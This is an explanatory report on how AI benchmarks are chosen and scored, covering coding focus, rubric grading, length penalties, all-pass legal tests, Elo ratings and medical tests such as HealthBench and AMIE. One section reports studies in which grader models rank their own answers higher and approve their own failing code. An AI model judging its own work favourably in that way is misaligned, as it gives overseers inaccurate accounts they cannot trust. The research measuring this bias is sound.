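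The labs also use their own models. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Anthropic was producing more code per person, and individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. A better coding model therefore helps the company build the next one, which gives its engineers good reason to measure coding closely.

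In the same study, however, Anthropic's staff also closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts, and non-technical employees had so much output from their agents that reading all of it would have taken half their working week. If labs chose what to test only out of self-interest, they should test clear business writing more than they do. Coding is probably still tested most because it is both useful to labs and easy to check.

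### What the safety frameworks cover

Labs also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they will look for before releasing a model. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The framework sets no standard for treating patients or teaching pupils.

Cyberattacks and AI research both depend on programming, so a lab with such a framework has to test coding skills whether or not programmers buy its product. Concern about biological weapons leads to tests of laboratory knowledge, which may partly explain why life-science research has more tests than healthcare in each of the four 2026 documents counted earlier. The framework therefore makes some technical tests close to compulsory. A policy on catastrophic risks understandably doesn't cover teaching, so a lab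 tests teaching only if someone there decides to.

### How the tests compare with jobs and everyday use

Wang and colleagues compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the work Americans are paid to do. They used O\*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into tasks and activities. To reduce costs, they sampled 10,288 of the benchmark tasks and had GPT-5 match each one to the kinds of work and skills it involved. When people checked a sample of the matches, they agreed with about 90% of them.

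By their figures, computing and mathematical occupations account for 7.6% of US employment but dominate the benchmarks. Management makes up 1.4% of the benchmark examples, although 88% of its work is digital and so within reach of an AI agent. Law makes up 0.3%, although 70% of its work is digital. The skills tested are mostly finding information and working with computers. The benchmarks largely neglect dealing with other people, which nurses and teachers do all day.

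Anthropic's June report puts computing and mathematical occupations at 4% of US employment, about half of Wang and colleagues' figure. Both use the same federal employment data, so the difference probably comes from how each processed it. The lower figure makes the mismatch between testing and employment even larger. A more serious limitation is that Wang and colleagues left out tests that a model can finish in a single step, such as exam questions, and they acknowledge that such tests cover some neglected fields well. Their study is good evidence about tests of agents, but it can't show how much medical testing there is overall.

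Employment is also an imperfect guide to what people want from a chatbot. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. Only 4.2% of the messages were about programming, while about 10% were requests for tutoring or teaching. Writing made up 24% of all messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which summarises the study. It was the most common use at work, making up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. About two-thirds of writing requests were to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user supplied.

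More recent data show the same pattern. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, still lists practical guidance (which includes tutoring), writing and information-seeking as the leading uses. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing tasks at work. All these figures leave out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September, says its sample probably underrepresents business and technical use for this reason. Programming must therefore be a larger part of OpenAI's business than 4.2% suggests.

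Claude's users are more technical. In June, about 30% of use was for computing and mathematical tasks, and 4% was for management tasks. But even these users do a great deal of other work with Claude. In its chat service and Cowork, a tool for longer tasks, about a third of conversations produced written documents such as reports and presentations, and about a sixth produced code or other technical work. Coursework fell from 19% of claude.ai conversations in November to 12% in February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Medical questions become more common at weekends, when people use Claude less for work.

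Anthropic can therefore justify many of its coding tests by pointing to its users. OpenAI would find that harder, because its September table has six coding tests and none for teaching, while consumers ask ChatGPT for tutoring more than twice as often as for programming help.

A better defence of the labs' focus is that coding is useful in many other fields. A model that can write software can also clean up a hospital's data or build an interactive lesson, and Wang and colleagues accept that progress in programming could speed up other kinds of work. People already use coding tools for other work. Anthropic found that the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt, compared with 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork. This shows that people trust a coding agent to write, but it doesn't show that the agent writes well or whether ability in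 one field carries over to another.

A lab could also argue that customers are better placed to test models in their own fields, since a hospital has clinicians and realistic cases, and a school knows its curriculum. This argument holds for institutions with the money and staff to run a careful test. But in June 2025, 73% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans were unrelated to paid work. A parent helping with homework, or a patient wondering about a new symptom, can't run such a test before relying on the answer.

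## How open-ended answers are scored

A grader, usually another language model, can mark an open-ended answer against a rubric or pick the better of two answers to the same task. The grader's biases, any correction for answer length and the rule for passing can all change a model's score, and sometimes which model ranks first.

### From criteria to a percentage

Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, or about ten for each. A criterion carries positive points if it describes something a good answer does, and negative points if it describes a mistake. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met. Pombal, Rei and Martins explain in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that the grader does not see the points. The score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the maximum possible, according to OpenAI's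 description in HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Only positive points count towards the maximum, because a perfect answer would make none of the listed mistakes.

Suppose the question is again about the 78-year-old father who fell while taking a blood thinner, and a reply does the following on an invented rubric:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
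|---|---|---|
| Urges a prompt medical check | +10 | Yes |
| Asks whether he hit his head | +7 | No |
| Lists warning signs to watch for | +5 | Yes |
| Tells him to stop his blood thinner | −8 | Yes |

The reply earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points out of a possible 10 + 7 + 5 = 22, or 32%. Without the advice to stop the medicine, it would have scored 15 out of 22, or 68%. A panel of physicians who considered that advice more dangerous and set the penalty at 15 points would have given the same reply zero. The percentage therefore depends on the weights the experts choose as well as on the model's answer.

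It also depends on whether the grader's verdicts are right. The best check is to have experts mark some of the same answers, and HealthBench includes a set of physicians' verdicts for this purpose. Pombal and colleagues tested five large models as graders against these verdicts. All scored above 0.6, where 1 means full agreement, which is within the range HealthBench's creators reported for solid graders. A grader shouldn't be expected to reach 1, because physicians also disagree with one another.

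Model graders make mistakes even when no expertise is needed. IFEval tests whether a model follows simple instructions, such as using no commas, which a program can check. When Pombal and colleagues had 12 models do the checking instead, the models were right between 81% and 91% of the time.

Some checks compare models only with other models. For a finance test, Anthropic checked that its grader ranked older Claude models in the expected order. In July, Artificial Analysis compared its single grader for a legal test with a panel of other leading models. Such checks can expose an erratic grader but not a mistake that all the models share.

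### Correcting for length

A longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria, so a model can raise its score by writing more. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjusting for which model wrote it and where it appeared in the list.

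Some of the preference for longer answers may be reasonable. On Stanford HAI's *MedArena*, where clinicians choose between models' answers, the most common reason for a choice was depth and detail, at 32%. But Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment in which model graders still gave high scores to long answers that researchers had paired with unrelated questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out the company's correction. An answer of 2,000 characters, a little over 300 words, keeps its score. On HealthBench Professional, each further 500 characters cost 1.47 points, and shorter answers gain at the same rate:

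adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (length − 2,000) ÷ 500

GPT-6 Astra had a raw score of 68.2 and an average answer length of 3,185 characters. The penalty is 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, or about 3.5 points in this case, which lowers the score to 64.7. A model whose answers grew from 2,000 to 4,000 characters would need a raw score almost six points higher to keep the same adjusted score.

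On the original HealthBench, the penalty is 2.99 points per 500 characters, and it changes the order of OpenAI's models:

| Model | Raw score | Average length (characters) | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.4 | 1,930 | 55.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

GPT-6 Astra ranks third on raw scores and first on scores adjusted for length. It scores 1.8 points higher than GPT-5.5 with the adjustment and 1.5 points lower without it. Some adjustment is sensible, because people have to read these answers and a lab could otherwise raise its score with padding. But deducting points at a flat rate is crude, because it penalizes a useful warning as much as a repeated one and makes no allowance for questions that need a long answer.

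### When every criterion has to be met

The Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal AI company Harvey, gives no partial credit. Partial credit suits a chat about symptoms better than a document a company will rely on when spending hundreds of millions of dollars. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes more than 1,200 tasks across 24 areas of legal practice. In each, a model gets a short instruction, like one from a partner to a junior lawyer, and a folder of documents, only some of which matter.

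In one task, a fictional company is about to be bought for $458 million. The model has to find which of the company's contracts contain terms triggered by a change of owner, judge the risk to the deal and write a memo for the board. The rubric has 57 yes-or-no criteria covering nine legal problems planted in the files, and the memo passes only if it meets all 57. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because either missing risk could change the price or surface after the deal closes.

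The rule greatly affects the score. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos 5 on 1,235 of the tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader. The model met 92.0% of the criteria on average but fully passed only 16.91% of the tasks. The median task had 56 criteria. If a model had an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion, it would have about a 1% chance of meeting all 56.

The 1% prediction is rough because the tasks vary in length, but length can't explain the difference. If errors were independent, even the task with the shortest rubric, at 23 criteria, would have a pass rate of about 15%, which is still below the actual figure. Mythos 5's failures must therefore cluster, with many in some documents and none in others. The design of the rubrics makes this likely. In the takeover task, each planted problem has four to nine criteria, so a model that overlooks one contract can fail several at once.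 Clustered errors are better for a law firm than scattered ones because some documents are complete, but someone still has to find out which documents those are.

The strict rule also separates models with similar average scores. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the criteria and Claude Opus 4.8 met 91.1%, but Fable 5 passed 14.2% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 passed 7.5%. Of the 28 models in that July test, 13 passed no tasks. Harvey (2026) had reported 13.3% for Fable 5 in June. On a set of 120 tasks, the size of Harvey's private test set, that differs from the July result by one task.

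All-pass grading leaves little room for mistakes in how the test is written or graded. A grader that wrongly failed one criterion in 100, at random, would reject about 43% of perfect documents with 56 criteria. A criterion that can't be met is worse, because no model can pass that task. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports that Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the 120 private tasks. If each was in a different task, one task in seven had been impossible to pass. Vals AI also fixed a bug that had kept graders from seeing tracked changes, which show the words a model inserted or deleted in a contract.

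Google's Gemini 4 Argon led on the corrected set in November. It met 96.3% of the criteria and passed 27.08% of the tasks, averaged across two graders.

A rubric can also miss errors that its writers did not foresee. Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that invented facts strongly affected which documents lawyers preferred. Artificial Analysis therefore worked with Harvey on a new version, the *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, which also checks each document against its sources and scores the task zero if the document contains a serious fabrication. On the current leaderboards, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores about the same at Vals AI (16.3%) and Artificial Analysis (15.0%), while Meta's Muse Wonder Full scores 23.3% at Vals AI and only 13.1% at Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis counted 0.62 serious fabrications per task for Muse Wonder Full and 0.06 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The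 two organisations also use different graders, so the new check may not account for the whole difference.

### Choosing the better of two answers

Experts may find it easier to say which of two reports is better than to list in advance everything a good report should contain. Pairwise comparison makes use of this, and it needs no rubric. Testers usually convert the wins and losses into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is:

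P(win) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A model that leads another by 400 points is expected to win 91% of their comparisons (1 ÷ 1.1), which is odds of ten to one. In June, Fable 5 was at the top of the leaderboard for GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, about 42 points ahead of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ten to the power of −42/400 is about 0.785, and 1 ÷ 1.785 is 56%, so Fable 5 would be expected to lose 44 of every 100 comparisons with Opus 4.8.

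Anthropic scores an internal finance test by comparing models' results in pairs. The test has 294 tasks, including building and auditing financial models, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 2,491 comparisons. A Bradley–Terry fit then finds the ratings that make the observed wins most likely. Anthropic fixed Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1,000, which put Opus 4.8 at 1,222 and Fable 5 at 1,374. The 152-point gap implies that Fable 5 should win 71% of its comparisons with Opus 4.8, and it won 74%. Some mismatch is normal because each model's single rating has to fit its results against all the others.

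Anthropic left ties out of these win rates, so 74% is a share of the comparisons that had a winner. A rating also shows only how a model compares with the others in the test, so one model would still come first even if every model produced a valuation that no bank could use.

### Graders that favour their own answers

Pombal and colleagues found that pairwise comparison also produces the most bias in graders towards their own answers, perhaps because it sets those answers directly against another model's. Rubrics reduce this bias but don't remove it. On HealthBench, the team compared each grader's scores with the majority verdict of five models from different companies. GPT-5 gave its own answers a relative bonus of about four points out of 100, and Google's small Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. Meta's Llama models showed no clear favouritism.

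The bias was stronger for negative criteria, and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals. In the example of the father's fall, a grader that overlooked the advice to stop the blood thinner, a negative criterion, would raise the score from 32% to 68%. Because the majority verdict came from models, not physicians, the study measures how far each grader departs from the other graders, not from a doctor.

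Programming provides a firmer test of whether models favour their own answers, because running the code shows whether it works. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to approve its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models, partly because its failures are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared code of similar difficulty, GPT-5 was still 7 to 15 times as likely to approve its own failures in three of four difficulty groups, and in the easiest group it approved none of them. GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so a grader can be very accurate on average and still be unfair when comparing models of similar ability.

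Ansari and colleagues found the same favouritism in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. To measure it, they took the average rank that the seven other models gave an answer and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it second, the bias would be +2. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.97 for Opus 5.

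This method separates favouritism from justified confidence. Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the panel as a whole also ranked Opus 5 first by a wide margin. Alibaba's two Qwen models rarely ranked their own answers highly because those answers were the weakest, but they still ranked them higher than the other models did.

The grading models were not told who had written each answer. When Ansari and colleagues added the names for 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the rubric left it almost unchanged, at 1.26 places. The models therefore seem to respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning, which hiding the names does little to prevent. Ansari and colleagues had not finished comparing the rankings with physicians' judgments, so they can show that the graders disagree in ways that favour their own answers, but not which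 grader is closest to a physician's view.

Using several graders from different companies helps reduce bias. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote reduced the bias on IFEval, though some remained, and was at least as accurate as the individual graders. For its legal test, Artificial Analysis now averages the verdicts of GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, and reports "minimal self-preference" among them. This conflicts less than it seems to with the findings of Ansari and colleagues, because they asked for rankings, while the legal graders check specific facts one criterion at a time.

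Anthropic, by contrast, used one of its own models as the only grader for HealthBench in June. Grader bias is less of a concern in the finance comparisons, since all the models were Claudes. If Opus 4.8 favoured its own style when grading, that would have helped it against Fable 5, but it still lost.

### One benchmark, several scores

OpenAI tested Claude Fable 5 on HealthBench Professional, using GPT-5.4 as the grader, and got 60.9%. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, using Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader. Anthropic presented its result in a chart, and a commenter on the forum Hacker News gave the score as 66.0%. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* lists the same figure under Fable 5. Both companies corrected their scores for answer length.

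A grader's favouritism could produce a gap of about five points, but the grader can't account for all of this one. Fable 5's safeguards block some questions about biology and chemistry, and a clinical question could trigger them. OpenAI says it let Claude Opus 5 answer when Fable 5.1 refused, but doesn't say how it treated refusals by Fable 5. Anthropic also ran the model at maximum effort and averaged five trials, while OpenAI reports the best result at any effort level. Nor does a grader from OpenAI necessarily score Claude too low. In the HealthBench comparison by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 overrated Claude Sonnet 4.5 by two points relative to its own average.

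On September 22, almost three weeks after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench results to correct a misconfiguration, which it did not describe. The revision raised the HealthBench Professional score from 63.4, the figure in the launch post, to 64.7, and the gain over GPT-5.6 Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2. The corrected score is higher than the one OpenAI measured for Fable 5 but lower than the one Anthropic measured for Mythos 5.

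Independent testers had trouble measuring Fable 5. When its safeguards flagged a question in June, Anthropic's apps passed it to the weaker Opus 4.8, while the API refused it unless the tester had switched on the same fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Artificial Analysis counted the weaker model's answers as part of Fable 5's score on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. Vals AI published one set of scores with the fallback and another that treated every refusal as a failure.

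For most work, the fallback made little difference. Vals AI's overall score for Fable 5 was 75.14% with it and 74.92% without it. On GPQA Diamond, which has only science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% without the fallback, and the model's rank fell from second to 94th. The higher score is more useful to users of Anthropic's apps, where the switch to Opus 4.8 is automatic, though it partly measures Opus 4.8. A hospital that builds a tool on the API and leaves the fallback off would get the refusals.

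## How medical ability is tested

The earliest medical benchmarks for language models came from exams for doctors. The best known, MedQA, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Most describe a patient in a paragraph and ask for the diagnosis or the next step. In late 2022, a model from Google's Med-PaLM project answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly, roughly enough to pass the real exam. Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% in 2023, and by 2025 models were scoring about 99%, according to *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui et al., 2025).

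MedQA is saturated. Bedi and colleagues also doubt that exams like it show whether a model is ready for clinical work, because the questions leave out the abbreviations and contradictions of real patient records. They cite a review of healthcare tests in which only 5% used real patient records and about 64% covered only licensing exams and diagnosis.

Harder exam questions can again reveal differences between models. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models, many of them small, on public medical benchmarks. The models averaged 78% on MedQA but only 24% on MedXpertQA, which requires expert-level reasoning. Some models, notably the smaller ones and xAI's Grok 4, were also sensitive to the order of the answer options, so a multiple-choice score can depend partly on where the right answer appears.

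### Conversations marked against criteria

OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians and released it in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, most of them synthetic. Each ends with a user's message, and the model writes the next reply. The physicians wrote criteria for grading the replies, which cover accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to the user's circumstances and whether the reply sends people to a doctor when they need one. A reply can therefore lose points for confusing jargon even if its facts are right. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66.7%. The two scores are not directly comparable, but both leave plenty of room for improvement.

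Bedi and colleagues object that HealthBench resembles an advice line with no follow-up, and that its criteria reward exhaustive, cautious answers. In the example of the father's fall, a model could earn points for asking whether he hit his head, but the test would end before anyone answered. HealthBench therefore doesn't test whether the model would use the answer well. It also leaves out much of a clinician's routine work, such as reviewing orders.

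Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* reports that OpenAI has also compared a model directly with doctors. Physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access. A second panel of physicians compared these with replies from GPT-5.5 Instant and older models, in 3,500 reviews. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant higher than the physicians on accuracy, communication and completeness, and found that it missed fewer warning signs. This is stronger evidence than a HealthBench score because doctors judged the replies. But OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and writing a reply to a stranger is only a small part of most doctors' work.

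The company also monitors real health conversations on ChatGPT. It says the share of replies with at least one flagged factual issue fell by 71% in two months. That could be a fall from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%, so the figure shows progress but not how often ChatGPT is wrong.

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, tests help for clinicians instead of patients. Physicians wrote its 525 conversations, which cover consultation, documentation and medical research. An invented case on documentation:

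> A hospital doctor pastes in rough notes on a 71-year-old woman recovering from pneumonia and asks for a discharge letter to her family doctor. According to the notes, she has two days of antibiotics left, once had a rash after taking penicillin, and needs a repeat chest X-ray in six weeks because of a shadow on her lung.

A rubric might award points for stating when the X-ray is due, how long to continue the antibiotics and how the patient reacted to penicillin, and deduct points for any blood pressure reading that isn't in the notes. A well-written letter that leaves out the X-ray could delay a cancer diagnosis, so the X-ray criterion should carry a lot of weight.

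GPT-6 Astra's corrected score on this test is 64.7%. Because the test has only 525 cases, chance affects the average score more than on HealthBench. If a model's scores on individual conversations had a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error on its average would be about 2.6 points, compared with 0.8 points for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. A lead of a point or two could then easily be due to chance. The test also can't show whether a busy doctor would notice a mistake in the letter before signing it.

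### Patient records and insurers' websites

Clinicians and their staff do many things that neither exams nor conversations cover. For MedHELM, Bedi and colleagues listed 121 tasks in five categories (clinical decisions, notes, communication with patients, research and administration) and had 29 clinicians check the list. They assembled 35 benchmarks to cover these tasks, 13 of them new. They keep 14 of the datasets private, partly so that developers can't train on them.

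Bedi and colleagues tested nine models, all from early 2025 or before. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 out of 1 on communication with patients, but only between 0.53 and 0.63 on administration. This gap is hard to interpret because the marking differed. Three language models marked free text on a five-point scale, which allows partial credit, while many closed questions required an exact match. Bedi and colleagues report that the three marking models agreed with clinicians slightly better than clinicians agreed with one another, but they checked only 56 answers, too few to establish this.

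Several of the same researchers later tested administration more realistically. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) uses imitations of a patient-record system, two insurers' websites and a fax service, filled with invented patients. The designs drew on more than 100 hours of watching staff at work. Healthcare administrators helped to write the 135 tasks, and two specialists in hospital billing reviewed a sample of 40.

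One kind of task is prior authorisation, in which a clinic asks an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. The model has to find the diagnosis and supporting notes in the patient's record, fill in the insurer's form, submit it and write the outcome in the record. Other tasks test whether the model stops when it should, for example when an order for medical equipment lacks valid documents. A program carries out 1,177 of the benchmark's 1,698 checks, and GPT-5.4 judges the other 521, which involve free text. As in Harvey's legal test, a model that fails a single check fails the whole task.

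The two strongest agents in April 2026 used computer-control tools from the models' own developers:

| Type of work | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | 60 | 38.3% | 26.7% |
| Appeals against refused claims | 60 | 25.0% | 18.3% |
| Medical equipment orders | 15 | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| All tasks | 135 | 36.3% | 26.7% |

GPT-5.4 passed 82.8% of the individual checks, more than any other agent, but completed fewer whole tasks than Claude. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 11 of the 15 equipment orders with Anthropic's control software and none with the researchers' own. Common failures included forgetting information from earlier screens and avoiding file downloads and uploads, which many of the tasks require.

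After the researchers trained Qwen 3.5, an open model, on 100 of the tasks, it completed 14 of the remaining 35, compared with six before training. Claude Opus 4.6 completed nine in the same set-up. Low scores therefore partly reflect a lack of training on this kind of software, and a lab could probably raise its score quickly by training on similar tasks. Both labs have released much stronger models since April, so these results are a poor guide to what the best agents can do now.

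HealthAdminBench's imitation websites never change, log the user out or ask for a security code. *CHI-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for healthcare agents, adds that HealthAdminBench has no separate library of insurers' policies to study and no live conversation with patients or colleagues.

OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026), published on November 16, presents the company's own test results on performance, safety and cost in clinical and administrative workflows. Its opening example is a request to an insurer for an MRI scan, for which staff now copy details by hand from the patient's record to a separate website. OpenAI is developing the agents with Abridge, Ambience, Cigna Healthcare and CVS Health for work that includes referrals, discharge planning and contact with patients between visits. Landi reports in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating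 with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (2026) that these companies are already applying the agents to specific workflows.

The headline of *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT for Healthcare*, a trade-press report (Pennic, 2026), gives a figure of 99% for clinical safety. If that is the share of whole tasks done safely, one task in 100 goes wrong. The risk is much higher if it is the share of individual checks passed. HealthAdminBench, for example, has about 12.6 checks per task, and an agent with an independent 99% chance of passing each one would fail at least one in about 12% of tasks. A hospital would also need to know how serious the failures were, since a wrong fax number and a wrong drug dose could each count as one. OpenAI released the figures on the day it launched the agents for healthcare customers, so they deserve the same caution as other launch results.

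### Google's staged consultations

Google tests medical conversation with a research system called AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). It publishes the results in research papers, so a count of launch documents would miss them. AMIE is closer to a general-purpose model than its name suggests. In its first clinic study, it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro without medical fine-tuning and relied on instructions to guide it through taking a history, checking its hypotheses and explaining possible diagnoses.

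Most AMIE studies use a format from medical schools, where students examine actors who play patients and assessors mark the students against a checklist. This tests whether the model can ask for information and then use it, which HealthBench can't test. The early studies used text chat and focused on diagnosis. A later study, which Google published in *Nature*, compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors at managing disease. Specialists who did not know which plans came from AMIE judged its overall reasoning to be as good as the doctors' and its plans to be more precise and closer to clinical guidelines.

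AMIE began holding consultations by live video in August 2026. *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) describes a system with three parts that work at once. One talks to the patient, another plans the consultation and a third watches and listens for signs such as laboured breathing. Fifteen actors took part in 300 consultations based on 100 scenarios, each with AMIE on video, AMIE in text or one of ten doctors on video. Twenty other doctors marked the results.

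The markers rated AMIE on video as equal to the doctors on history-taking, diagnosis, treatment and communication. They rated it higher at drawing out physical signs and guiding patients through an examination, and the actors gave it better marks for empathy. The study had only ten doctors, so a few unusually weak or strong ones could have shifted the comparison. It also covered only conditions that an actor can imitate, and Palepu and Schaekermann acknowledge that this left out some in which seeing and hearing the patient would matter for the diagnosis.

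Another Google system, the AI co-clinician, did less well against doctors. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*, physicians preferred its answers to those of other AI tools, but experienced doctors beat it in simulated consultations, especially at spotting critical warning signs and conducting physical examinations. AMIE's advantage in examinations may therefore depend on its design or on the doctors and scenarios in the study.

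Google has also tried AMIE with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with it in the days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one under the study's safety rules. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. Independent clinicians found no significant difference between AMIE's diagnoses and those of the patients' own doctors, but considered the doctors' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective.

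The doctors received AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before the appointment, so their answers were not independent of AMIE's, and the list may have improved them. The doctors could also examine the patient, which AMIE could not. The study excluded some of the people for whom a text interview would be hardest or riskiest: people with emergencies or mental health complaints, pregnant patients, people whose main language was not English, and people who had only a phone to chat on.

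In October, *The Lancet* published a version of the study (Schaekermann, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, 2026). That version covers 98 patients. There were "no safety stops", but *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that the supervising physicians corrected or added to as many as six of the chats. It also notes that Google's parent company funded the study and that there was no comparison group. A nationwide randomised study with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, was still under way in August.

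### Who writes the tests

| Test | Built by | What the model does | Who or what marks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | OpenAI | Replies to a question about health | A model, using physicians' criteria |
| HealthBench Professional | OpenAI | Helps a clinician with a case, document or research question | A model, using a rubric |
| HealthAdminBench | Stanford University and Kinetic Systems | Handles insurance and equipment requests | A program and a model |
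| MedHELM | Stanford University and Microsoft | Answers questions and writes text across five areas of medical work | Programs and three models |
| Medmarks | Sophont, MedARC and Prime Intellect | Answers exam questions, does calculations and writes free text | Programs and, for most free text, two models |
| AMIE consultations | Google | Interviews an actor or a patient | Physicians |

Anthropic reports its models' results on both of OpenAI's conversation tests, so buyers can compare rival models on the same cases. This is unusual, because most benchmarks in the 2025 announcements appeared in only one developer's launches.

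A company that writes a test has an advantage on it, even if it never trains on the questions. OpenAI's physicians help define how ChatGPT should behave and also develop the criteria for evaluating it, so the model will tend to give the kind of answer they reward. If the physicians are right, patients benefit too. But a rival model that asks one short question before giving any advice might lose points, even if some doctors would prefer that approach.

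The two labs' scores on HealthBench Professional differ even for the same model, so they don't establish how large this advantage is. Independent runs are therefore valuable. Medmarks, by Warner and colleagues, provides some, although the models it tested are now about a year old. It ranked models by how often they beat others on the same benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on questions with machine-checkable answers but eighth of 12 on open-ended ones, which include HealthBench. Three of the top four models on the open-ended tests were OpenAI's, and an OpenAI model helped grade all of these tests. The grader's preference for familiar answers may have contributed to this result, but Gemini may also have written worse answers.

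A small medical model, Baichuan-M2, ranked just above Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the open-ended tests, so a general-purpose model from a leading lab is not always the better choice for medicine. Warner and colleagues also provide separate training questions for eight of their 30 benchmarks. These could help developers improve medical models, but training on them will make high scores on those eight benchmarks less informative about other kinds of questions.

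### Data from watches and glucose monitors

Many people now ask chatbots about data they collect themselves, such as sleep, steps or blood sugar. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (Mirhosseini and Sefidgar, 2026) reviewed eight benchmarks that cover such questions, including the few relevant cases in HealthBench. Of the 27,801 tasks sorted by type, 99.5% were data analysis. Most required a single value, an average or a trend, such as last month's total running distance. The other 140 or so dealt with matters such as advice based on the data or problems with its quality.

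The 99.5% probably overstates the imbalance because it leaves out two of the eight benchmarks, which had not published their full task sets. These two cover diabetes management decisions and health coaching, and both are likely to involve more advice. The coaching benchmark comes from Google's personal health agent, which human raters assessed. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the agent did better than Gemini on personal health tasks but left safety gaps in 17% of its summaries.

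Mirhosseini and Sefidgar found several common uses that the benchmarks test little or not at all. People want help deciding what to track, setting up their tools, and resuming tracking after a lapse. They also ask about delayed effects, such as whether symptoms follow a day after drinking alcohol. Only one of the eight benchmarks included questions about changes in medication use, which matter a great deal to people with chronic illnesses.

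Some of the questions were also unlike anything a person would ask, such as "How many days have I slept for 519 minutes or less today?" Real questions tend to be vague, and people expect the chatbot to ask what they mean. However, all the benchmarks that others can reuse score a single reply. One of the eight benchmarks labelled questions "unanswerable" if they needed clarification. If someone asks for their average sleep after not wearing their watch for three nights, the most helpful reply may be to point out the missing nights and ask about them.

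## Where medical claims hold and where they fail

### Exam questions with something changed

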